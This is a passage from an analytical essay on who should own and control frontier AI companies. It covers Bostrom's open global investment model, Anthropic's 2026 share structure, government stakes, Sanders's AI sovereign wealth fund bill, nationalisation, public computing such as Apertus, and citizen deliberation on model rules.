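Bostrom also argues that a company with shareholders around the world would be fairer than a project owned by the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything.

Americans are about 4.2 percent of humanity. If they owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the global Gini coefficient for ownership of the project would be about 0.96. The coefficient is based on a curve that plots the cumulative share owned against the cumulative share of the world's population, starting with those who own nothing. Here the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8 percent of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so it equals 0.021. The Gini coefficient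 is 1 minus twice that area, or 0.958.

Bostrom guesses that the figure for world stock ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so ownership of the company would be somewhat less unequal. He starts from an estimate of 0.89 for all wealth and raises it slightly because stocks are more concentrated. In the United States, for example, the richest 1 percent own about 35 percent of all wealth but 54 percent of listed shares.

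The true figure could easily be higher. If a fraction *q* of humanity owns any stock, and the coefficient among owners is *g*, the coefficient for everyone is 1 − *q*(1 − *g*). If *g* is 0.8, a world figure of 0.91 would require 45 percent of humanity to own stock, including through pensions and funds. If only a fifth did, the figure would be 0.96, the same as for the American project.

Bostrom expects taxes on the company's profits and its shareholders' gains to help, since governments would spend the money on their citizens. But most of that money would go to the United States and other countries with many shareholders. Competition between several AI companies might do more for people in other countries, by turning some of the profit into lower prices.

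The comparison is even weaker as a measure of control. If one person owned 51 percent of a company and everyone else on Earth shared the remaining 49 percent equally, that person would win every vote. Yet the Gini coefficient would be 0.51, which indicates a much more equal distribution than either of Bostrom's figures.

He is right, though, that Americans might not control a national project equally. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, as vice-president, didn't learn of it until President Roosevelt died. The 0.96 figure is therefore too favorable to the government project as well. The calculation gives a little support to the view that shares would spread wealth more widely, but almost none to the view that they would spread control.

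### Votes that savers never cast

Many small investors own shares through a fund, and the fund's manager usually votes on their behalf. Bostrom cites a 2017 study which found that three American fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, controlled about 25 percent of the votes in S&P 500 companies. He compares this delegation to representative democracy.

Owning shares through a fund gives people less control than voting in an election. In an election, a billionaire and a bus driver have one vote each, and the bus driver can join other voters to remove the government. If she dislikes how her fund votes, she can only move her savings, and she may not be able to do even that if they are in a workplace pension.

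Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, but replies that they would probably have even less over a national project or a private company. He suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them, and let those people decide democratically how to use the votes.

Buying shares would be expensive for a country like Kenya. When Anthropic went public at a value of about $1.5 trillion, the 0.064 percent share that Kenya would get free under MacAskill's plan would have cost $960 million, or roughly $17 for every Kenyan. The government would have had to risk that money on a single company. If it waited until AGI looked certain, the shares would probably cost far more.

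### Who could buy Anthropic

In November 2026 Anthropic became the first of the leading specialist AI laboratories to let the public buy its shares directly. *Anthropic公布向全球散户配售的网络* (杨, 2026) lists 14 countries outside the United States, all of them rich, where the company planned to offer shares to individuals: nine in the European Economic Area, plus Switzerland, Britain, Japan, Australia and Canada.

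People elsewhere could buy only once trading began, and many did. Lukka (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reports that on its first day of trading the stock accounted for 40 percent of activity on the Indian investment platform INDmoney. Many of the buyers already used Claude.

In *Open Global Investment*, a summary of the model, Algon (2025) says that companies would be required to accept investment from foreign governments and individuals worldwide. Bostrom's paper describes only encouraging them to do so. A requirement would be much stronger, because companies free to choose will start with countries where many people have money to invest.

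Anthropic considered reserving up to 20 percent of its offering for individuals, according to *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026). Individuals reportedly received about 15 percent (第一财经, *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者*, 2026). *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) found that European and Swiss individuals received 9.65 million shares, about an eighth of the maximum on offer to them, and that the company did not say whether demand or its own allocation explained the shortfall.

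Anthropic (2026) reports that the whole offering was 1.127 billion shares, sold at $83 each for $93.5 billion. That is about 6 percent of the company at the $1.5 trillion valuation, so individuals bought roughly 1 percent of the company. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale, nearly twice as much as individuals seem to have spent.

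### What the shares control

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the American securities regulator, sets out five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
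| F | The seven founders, through a company that owns the only share | 50.1% | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which owns the only share | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters | No |

If every public shareholder opposed a proposal and the founders supported it, the founders would win by at least 50.1 percent to 49.9. Issuing more shares would not change that. According to the filing, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Their votes decide the matter if most of the founders can't agree, because the founders' votes are then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

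The founders can keep this power while owning very little of the company. Amodei owned only about 2 percent of Anthropic before the IPO, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98 percent of theirs and still have a say over the controlling share. That share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

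The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders' majority, elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. Anthropic set up the trust to help balance profit against the company's public purpose. It is an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. In late October, it had four trustees and one vacant seat. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

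The trust has formal power to check the founders. For example, it could use its four directors to replace the chief executive if he insisted on releasing a model they thought unsafe. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trust's majority is secure only as long as the staff don't side with the founders against it. That could matter in a dispute about slowing down, because many employees own shares whose value depends on growth.

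Public shareholders would gain some power if the founders left, since they could then elect the other three directors. But the trust's share has no expiry date, so public shareholders would still elect only a minority of the board. The public has no vote on who becomes a trustee.

Anthropic's structure has some features of Bostrom's example. It is a public benefit corporation with several share classes, and it has given non-voting shares to its own Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg puts the fund's stake at about 5 percent of the company and Vonk at 6.5 percent, perhaps because they count total shares differently. But Bostrom wanted both votes and profits to be widely spread, and Anthropic has spread only the profits. The company expects to pay no dividends in the foreseeable future, so investors can gain only if the share price rises.

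Small shareholders can still sue over how the directors balance profit against the public purpose if together they own $2 million of stock, the amount Delaware law requires in a listed company. At the flotation price, that was about 24,000 Anthropic shares, which a charity or a few hundred small investors could buy. Courts give directors a lot of freedom over this balance, so such a case would be hard to win, but it could force the directors to explain a reckless decision in public.

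### Should investors have more control?

Some readers of Bostrom's paper objected that a company run for its shareholders is badly suited to managing a technology that could kill everyone. Shareholders want returns and may be disappointed if a company delays a profitable model to test it. Open investment could also speed up the race. Anthropic raised more than $117 billion in two share sales, and it needs large amounts of computing power to stay at the frontier.

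The paper responds that AGI would affect its owners' lives so much that they would care about more than profit. American law already lets directors consider other goals, and public benefit corporations have even more freedom to do so. The paper also argues that governments would set the safety rules, whatever the shareholders wanted.

The argument about owners' lives is weaker than it sounds. A pension saver loses if AI causes a catastrophe, but the fund manager who casts her vote is judged on returns. People who think AI is too dangerous are also less likely to buy the shares, and those who become worried may sell them. Shareholders will therefore tend to be more optimistic about AI than the public, so giving them more votes would not necessarily make the company more careful. The answer about government rules is better, but most of the safety would then come from regulation, which could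 provide it under other forms of ownership too.

Anthropic's founders dealt with the same worry by keeping investors away from the important decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that this better protects long-term research from demands for quick profits, but leaves a few people to decide how the company treats safety and access. Vonk points out that without shareholder oversight, governments are the main outside check left.

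An AI company could give the public more influence without giving profit-seeking investors control of safety. For instance, shareholders might elect one or two directors with full access to safety reports, while an independent body kept the power to stop a release. But companies have little financial reason to offer this. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41 percent of American IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic offered shares with almost no power and investors still ordered several times as many as were available. Wider control through shares would therefore probably require a law or a stock exchange rule.

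## Government stakes and nationalisation

Governments can acquire shares for the public without asking anyone to buy them. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the American government take half of every large AI company, while President Trump was discussing smaller stakes that companies would hand over voluntarily. Other proposals would give the state less than either man wants, or a good deal more:

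| Option | What the public receives | What the government decides |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Part of any extremely large profits | Nothing |
| Minority stake | A few percent of the company's value | Little, unless the shares carry special vetoes |
| Sanders's fund | Half the company's value | It can block most decisions and perhaps choose the directors |
| Full nationalisation | All the profits and all the losses | Everything |
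| Secret national project | Whatever the government chooses to share | Everything, with little outside scrutiny |

### Promised profits and small stakes

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of their profits for the benefit of humanity if those profits ever became enormous compared with the world economy. Companies would sign it before anyone knows which of them will succeed. If the promise covered half of any profit above 1 percent of world output, and world output were $120 trillion, the threshold would be $1.2 trillion. A company that made a profit of $2 trillion in a year would then give away half of the $800 billion above it, or $400 billion.

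Signing the clause costs a company almost nothing today because it will probably never earn enough to trigger it. But a company that did earn that much would be richer than most governments and would have a strong reason to renegotiate. OpenAI had similar caps on profit and removed them in 2025, long before its profits came near them. The clause also leaves every decision about AI with the company.

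*Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman first suggested a minority government stake to Trump in early 2025. By June 2026, senior officials were discussing voluntary share transfers with AI executives, and the returns might go to American households. Trump said the public would become "a partner with the companies".

The administration had already taken stakes in other companies. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) describes how officials demanded 10 percent of the chip maker Intel in place of a grant agreed under President Biden. The stake is now worth about five times what the government paid. Deals with more than two dozen other companies followed, with almost no public debate. After the Intel deal, Trump said he hoped to have "many more cases like it", according to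 NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*.

In July OpenAI proposed giving the government 5 percent of itself. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) quotes a value of $42.6 billion for that stake, or about $125 per American. If a public fund held the stake and paid out 5 percent of its value each year, each American would get about $6 a year. Altman wanted every leading laboratory to contribute as much, but Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would.

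OpenAI made the offer days after the US government delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. Techdirt sees the talks as Trump demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit a model's release.

Owning shares in a company it regulates gives the government a conflict of interest, but it already has a similar one because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. If a company pays that rate in full, a 5 percent stake raises the government's total claim on its profits from 21 to about 25 percent, and a 50 percent stake raises it to about 60 percent. Shares make the conflict more visible, since an official who delays a model can see the public's holding lose billions of dollars within hours.

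Governments can also gain some control over a company without taking a share of its profits. A "golden share" gives its owner a veto over a few named decisions, and the Trump administration obtained one in U.S. Steel when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker. A golden share in an AI laboratory could let officials stop a dangerous training run without giving them a reason to want a higher share price. It would work much like a licence, so officials would likewise need to publish their reasons and allow appeals.

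### What Sanders's bill would take

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June, three months before he unveiled his ban on superintelligence. The bill would tax any company with more than $200 million in yearly revenue from AI data centres, the chips and computers used in them, models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or advanced robots. The Treasury would adjust the compute figure every year to account for better training methods, which avoids the main weakness of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The bill defines robots less carefully, and would probably cover a farm-machinery company that sells driverless tractors.

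Companies would pay the tax once, in newly issued stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 to the government. Someone who owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent. Whenever the company issued more shares, it would have to issue the same number to the government, so later fundraising would not reduce the government's 50 percent stake. A company that handed over too little would face a penalty calculated as if the rate were 60 percent.

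The bill would give the government half of every class of share, so founders who hold most of a company's votes would lose their majority. At Anthropic, the founders' share of the votes would fall from 50.1 percent to about 25 percent. The government would also get a duplicate of the single share that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven directors. The bill doesn't specify what would happen if the government and the trust wanted different directors.

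A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would cast the government's votes. Its seven members would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They would send representatives to each company's board. These representatives could pursue the same goals even at the expense of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

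*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, the newspaper article in which Sanders previewed the bill, proposed giving the government "equal representation on each company's board". The bill gives it as many seats as its shares can elect, which could be more than half. At most listed companies, whoever casts the most votes fills every seat. If holders of a fifth of the other shares don't vote, the commission's 50 percent stake would carry 50 of every 90 votes cast, or 56 percent, enough to choose the whole board.

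The bill would also break up companies that combine AI with other business. Google would have 90 days to separate its models, AI chips and data centres from search and advertising, and the two resulting businesses could not share directors or enter joint ventures. By comparison, the break-up of AT&T in the 1980s took nearly two years after the company agreed to it. The bill also forbids any organisation with another line of business from holding an AI company. Read strictly, that would force Amazon and Google to sell their Anthropic shares, and might stop pension funds from buying any.

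### Where the $1,000 would come from

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that a yearly payout of 5 percent of the fund could give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

Finding $350 billion in cash is harder. One way to fund the cheques would be to sell 5 percent of the fund's shares each year. If the fund didn't replace those shares, the public's stake would shrink from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years (50 × 0.95¹⁰), and its share of the votes would fall too.

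The bill provides that no payout may "require the sale" of the fund's shares. It doesn't plainly forbid the commission from choosing to sell some, but it is clearly meant to keep the stake intact. If the fund sells no shares, the cash for payouts would have to come from company dividends, and many AI companies, including Anthropic, pay little or nothing. If the companies paid dividends worth 1 percent of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person.

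The commission could use its votes to push for larger dividends. But private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same amount per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the public to get $350 billion. That would leave less money for training new models. Sanders might welcome that, but it would also reduce the growth he expects to pay for health care and housing later. Congress would also have to approve each year's spending, so the bill doesn't guarantee anyone a payment.

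Payments to households would also vary, and would fall if AI companies lost value. Sanders's office argues that the companies would bear those losses, and the government would indeed have paid nothing for its shares. The yearly payment from Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites, dropped from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

Sanders's moral argument is that AI companies built their models from the "collective knowledge of humanity" without permission or payment. This is a good reason to share the proceeds, but it applies equally to Kenyan and American novelists, and the bill would pay only Americans. Bostrom's inequality comparison raises the same problem for any project with a single national owner.

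Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It would also face a constitutional challenge, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. Sanders calls the transfer a tax, and the courts would have to decide whether that exempts it from the compensation requirement.

### Taking the companies over

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), published on 30 October by the news site Zeteo, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the government should take full ownership of the AI companies. He says people outside the laboratories can't tell whether the owners are building a machine that could cause human extinction or committing fraud. Some of the companies' own researchers think AI could kill everyone, yet continue to build it. Ackerman considers the executives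 too untrustworthy to keep such a technology.

Ackerman opens by claiming that Anthropic's draft bill would permit a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. This is unfair, because the figure set the threshold at which the government could block a release, and a company whose model killed three people could still face lawsuits. His larger point still holds, since the public does depend on the companies for most of what it knows about the danger.

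Some readers took Ackerman's column for a plea to rescue the AI companies. He explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing. He contrasts this with France, which paid heavily for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

The Defense Production Act probably doesn't authorise what Ackerman wants. It lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' and direct the supply of scarce goods, but the power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, finds the law ambiguous even about lesser demands, such as making a company supply its technology on the government's terms. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in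 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A government takeover of an AI company would almost certainly also require a new law, as well as compensation for the owners.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on Schneier on Security, proposes a milder plan in which the government would step in only if investors lost faith in the companies. The public laboratories would refuse advertising, train on properly licensed data, aim for useful tools instead of AGI, and stop duplicating each other's huge training runs. Nationalising the companies at that point would cost much less than buying them while they were successful, but demand for Anthropic's shares makes a loss of faith look unlikely for now.

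A government that seized an AI laboratory might not get what makes it valuable. It could take the computers and the weights, but as jhallard emphasises in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, much of the knowledge needed to build the next model is in the heads of the staff. If a few hundred leading researchers resigned, the state would own an excellent model, but it would soon fall behind. This objection gets weaker as AI takes over more of the research.

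### A national Manhattan Project

The most powerful option is a secret government programme to build AGI before any rival, which a congressional commission recommended in 2024. Inside OpenAI, Brockman's 2017 sketch also ended with a government project. More recently, Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Altman as saying "it might be better if building AGI were a government project".

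The US Army set the goals of the Manhattan Project and owned its main plants, but it did not nationalise the companies it needed. Contractors such as the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plants. An AI version could work the same way. The government would pay for guarded data centres, require security clearances for staff, and hire one or more laboratories to train models there. Officials would decide when to test, pause or use the models.

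The Alexander Hamilton Society prefers a looser partnership, modelled on how President Roosevelt got Detroit's car makers to produce tanks and planes without seizing their factories. Control could also pass to the state gradually. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a private laboratory differs much less from a public one once governments help decide who may use a model and how the company must guard it.

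A national project has two advantages for safety. It could protect weights from foreign spies better than most companies can, and it would end the race between American laboratories. But it could make the race with China worse, as MacAskill's coalition might, and its secrecy would make American assurances even harder to believe.

Nationalisation would also remove most outside checks. A government can inspect a private laboratory, fine it or take it to court, but it would be both owner and regulator of a national project. The Manhattan Project depended on a huge workforce that could have refused to continue. A project whose AI did most of the research might need only a few hundred people, all given security clearance by the government they were supposed to restrain. MacAskill and Hadshar's worry about a project becoming a world government applies more strongly to a national project than to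 any private company.

### Competition, cronyism and surveillance

Adam Thierer, writing for R Street, a free-market think tank, rejects every form of state ownership, including small stakes. He expects officials to favour the companies they partly own, and the companies to spend their effort on pleasing officials. His best historical case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air fares and routes. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran it in the 1970s, found it so captured by the airlines that he helped to abolish it. But the board didn't own any airlines, so the example counts against licensing about as much as against public shareholding.

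Thierer would rather rely on broad taxes and general rules. Taxes could pay for the cheques Sanders wants without putting officials on company boards. But they would not give the public a say in what the companies build, so they are an adequate substitute for government stakes only if the aim is to share benefits and not to gain control.

The American Action Forum worries about one commission having representatives on the boards of competing companies. American law generally forbids the same person from serving as a director of two competitors, because the companies may stop competing. Sanders's bill bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals' competitive conduct, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the commission's representatives have identical goals.

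The bill's ban on coordination may be a mistake on safety grounds. A shareholder with half the votes in two rival laboratories could tell both to finish testing before either released a model. Few other American institutions could do that so easily. But the bill would probably forbid it, because setting release dates is competitive conduct. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and an exception for joint safety measures would help a good deal with that.

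David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worries more about surveillance and propaganda. Ma quotes his warning that a government-controlled AI could "rewrite history", spy on Americans and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Thierer points to a small precedent, in which the administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. He expects officials with similar influence over AI companies to pressure them over their models' answers.

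Wilkins and Tucker reply that public ownership is ordinary in other democracies, where governments hold shares in companies such as Volkswagen and Renault. They think the important question is whether the public gets a meaningful say. The comparison with car makers answers the charge of communism, but it is a weaker answer to Sacks, because AI systems, unlike cars, answer millions of people's questions about politics.

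A government can also apply pressure without owning shares. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic still refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The episode supports Sacks's fear more than Ackerman's remedy, because Anthropic could refuse as a private company, whereas the head of a nationalised laboratory would have been Hegseth's colleague or subordinate.

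### Who controls the controllers?

Under Sanders's bill, the president would nominate all seven commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. The president would choose from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader for four seats and the House speaker for the other three. For five of the seven seats, those leaders would have to consult senior members of both parties, but they would not have to take the advice. Sanders's office describes the candidates as coming from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, but if one party held the White House and both chambers, its leaders would choose every candidate.

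The bill has some sensible protections. No more than four commissioners may belong to the same party. Commissioners may not own shares in AI companies or work for one in the two years before their appointment or the five years after they leave. The commission must publish its votes every quarter, so outsiders could see whether it had supported or opposed a risky plan.

The protection against dismissal is less reliable. A president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members of the Federal Trade Commission had identically worded protection when Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025. The bill also doesn't stagger the commissioners' five-year terms, so the first seven would leave at about the same time and one president could replace them all.

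Sanders cites Norway's oil fund as a model, but Norway guards against political abuse of ownership by avoiding control of the companies it invests in. Its fund invests abroad and may not hold more than 10 percent of the voting shares in a listed company. Alaska's fund doesn't run oil companies either. Both funds are good evidence that a state can share wealth fairly over decades, but neither shows whether a state can own half of a powerful industry without its leaders using that power for their own ends.

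Staggered terms and nominee lists from the minority party would make Sanders's commission harder to capture. A stronger safeguard would be to limit its votes to a few matters, such as stopping a dangerous training run or release, and give it no power over a model's answers about politics. The public would lose some influence over jobs and prices, but a president who captured the commission would gain much less power.

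## Public computing, public models and citizen deliberation

A government can give the public some influence over AI without owning any part of the leading companies. It can pay for computers and models that are accountable to public institutions, much as it pays for libraries and state universities, so that people have an alternative to the companies' products. A government or a company can also ask a group of citizens to deliberate on how AI should behave, to try to change the products themselves.

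### What public money buys

A public computing centre supplies time on advanced chips. A biologist who needs 200 chips for a month applies to a committee, which decides whether her project deserves them more than someone else's. Whoever appoints that committee has a large say in what the centre is used for. The state can also pay researchers to train a public model, which everyone can use. The researchers choose the training data and decide how the model should answer.

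Switzerland has one of the most complete public models, Apertus (Latin for "open"). Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, in September 2025 (EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS, *Apertus*, 2025). The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page offers the training data, code, methods and alignment principles as well as the weights, so outsiders can check how the universities made the model. The model comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and its training text covers more than 1,000 languages.

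The larger model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. This gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. On chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, this would take 4.4 million chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, the final training run would cost about $11 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. The $117 billion from Anthropic's share sales would pay for ten thousand such runs.

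The other large programmes mostly supply computing, and several are still waiting for their money:

| Programme | Money | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | About $11 million for the final run (estimate) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations | Version 1.5 in use |
| National AI Research Resource, United States | $100 million for related regional hubs | About 5,000 H100 chips | Operations centre announced in September 2026 |
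| CalCompute, California | Left out of the state budget | None yet | Plan due on 1 January 2027 |
| AI gigafactories, European Union | €30 billion sought, about €1 billion committed by July 2026 | Up to seven sites with at least 100,000 chips each | Bidding open, operation planned for mid-2028 |

### Computers in search of a budget

The National AI Research Resource gives American researchers access to computing, data and models. It began as a pilot in 2024, and Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies donated some of its resources. A federal task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Jamison (2026), in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*, reports that the National Science Foundation has since chosen the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin to run an operations centre for it. Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to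 Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, describes a companion scheme that will start with ten regional hubs. If they split the full $100 million equally, each gets $10 million, enough for perhaps 300 advanced chips at $30,000 each, not counting buildings or electricity.

California Compute, a group that campaigns for public computing, puts the federal capacity at about 5,000 H100 chips and calls it insufficient. Those chips could repeat the Apertus run in five weeks. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take them 19 months, during which no other researcher in the country could use them.

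California's public computing programme, CalCompute, exists almost entirely in law. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI created a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. According to the text reproduced by CounselStack, the consortium has 14 members. The Secretary of Government Operations appoints eight, four from research institutions and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labour organisations, and a Senate committee appoints three ethicists, consumer advocates or similar representatives. The members would recommend who may use the cluster and how to choose among projects.

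All this takes effect only when the legislature funds it, which it has not done. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that the project was dropped from the budget in May. An independent group that had been working with the agency then formed a consortium, with the agency's approval, to deliver the plan. The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities. CalCompute, the nonprofit behind the work, has been seeking donations to pay for its research. The volunteers deserve credit for rescuing the plan, but nothing obliges a private group to give labour or consumer advocates the seats that the law reserved for them.

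In November the agency recommended paying for CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations. The surcharge would give the programme an income outside the yearly budget negotiations. Researchers could use the computers to test advanced models and look for security risks, but to examine a closed model they would also need the developer's permission or a law requiring the developer to give them access.

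The EU's gigafactories are the only programme here close to the scale of a frontier company. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reports that the EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion. That total, spread over several years, is less than half of what Microsoft alone planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Even with H100s, one site could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month. But Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for starting work, and if algorithms keep improving at the present rate, a run of that size may be far behind the frontier by then.

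The gigafactories' priorities are also partly commercial, because the investors who supply two-thirds of the money will want paying customers. A start-up with a large contract may well get chips before a university studying AI safety. Hoos and Irgens note that CERN avoids this problem by taking no private money. The Commission could protect the public purpose more cheaply than with full public funding by reserving a fixed share of chip time, say a third, for projects chosen by an independent panel.

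### What a model behind the frontier can change

Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up*, recalls that some early users called the Swiss AI model Apertus "unusable". A year later, people had downloaded it four million times and version 1.5 was closing the gap with its rivals, though it remained weak on important tasks.

Apertus has succeeded in work that doesn't need the best model. The canton of Ticino runs its own translation service on a version trained for translation, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *APERTVS.ai*. Netzwoche's *EPFL macht Apertus und Co. fit für das Gesundheitswesen* (2026) describes a set of tools for building fully open medical models, with Apertus as one of the foundations. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo. According to Anchisi's *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*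 (2026), this gave the researchers direct feedback from everyday use for the first time. Commercial laboratories get such feedback from millions of people every day, so the lack of it may explain part of the gap between Apertus and their models.

A public model gives its users the independence that any open model does, along with training data that anyone can inspect and developers who answer to a university rather than investors. Building one also preserves skills. If a country only buys AI, its regulators will have few people to hire who have trained a large model. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in a talk reported by Swissinfo, praised Apertus as proof that AI can serve public welfare "without economic interests and stolen data". Apertus supports that claim for a model with 70 billion weights, but nobody has shown that the same restraint about data could produce a frontier model.

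Public alternatives can also improve the terms that companies offer. *Why some California colleges are creating their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that California's community colleges have asked the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network. The University of California's earlier contract with OpenAI set a minimum of $10 per user per month. At that price, $21 million would buy a year of ChatGPT for 175,000 of the community colleges' roughly two million students. A working alternative would be useful in negotiations even if most students never used it. The University of California announced another OpenAI deal in November while considering a network of its own.

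None of this gives the public control over the decisions that worry people most. If Anthropic or OpenAI starts training a model that could automate AI research, the Swiss can't use Apertus to vote on it or stop it. Nor can they learn what the stronger model can do by studying a weaker one. Public provision gives more people access to AI, and control over the public model itself. To influence frontier development, a government would need to spend on the scale of a frontier company, or combine its computers with a legal right to test what the companies build.

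### From statements to a model's rules

Citizen deliberation costs far less than a data centre and can deal directly with the leading models. Organisers of a citizens' assembly typically invite thousands of randomly chosen households. Most people don't reply, and the organisers draw a smaller group by lot from those who do, adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts, argue in small groups and vote on proposals.

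Random selection keeps campaigners from filling a citizens' assembly, but small assemblies often leave out minorities. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population has a 67 percent chance of having no members among 40 randomly chosen people (0.99⁴⁰). Online voting can include many more people, but it eliminates most of the discussion.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried online voting in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what the researchers believed was the first language model trained on rules written by the public. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not balance the sample by race. The researchers also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because such participants had produced poor data in trials.

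The researchers used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's rules. After casting 30 votes, a participant could add statements for others to vote on. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275.

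Software sorted participants into two groups, each made up of people who tended to vote alike. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it, and the effective cut-off for the list was 0.723. A statement could therefore miss the list even if it was more popular overall than one that made it. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement with 98 percent support in the large group and 70 percent in the small one has 89 percent support overall, but it scores only 0.98 × 0.70, or 0.69, and misses the cut-off. A statement with 86 percent support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

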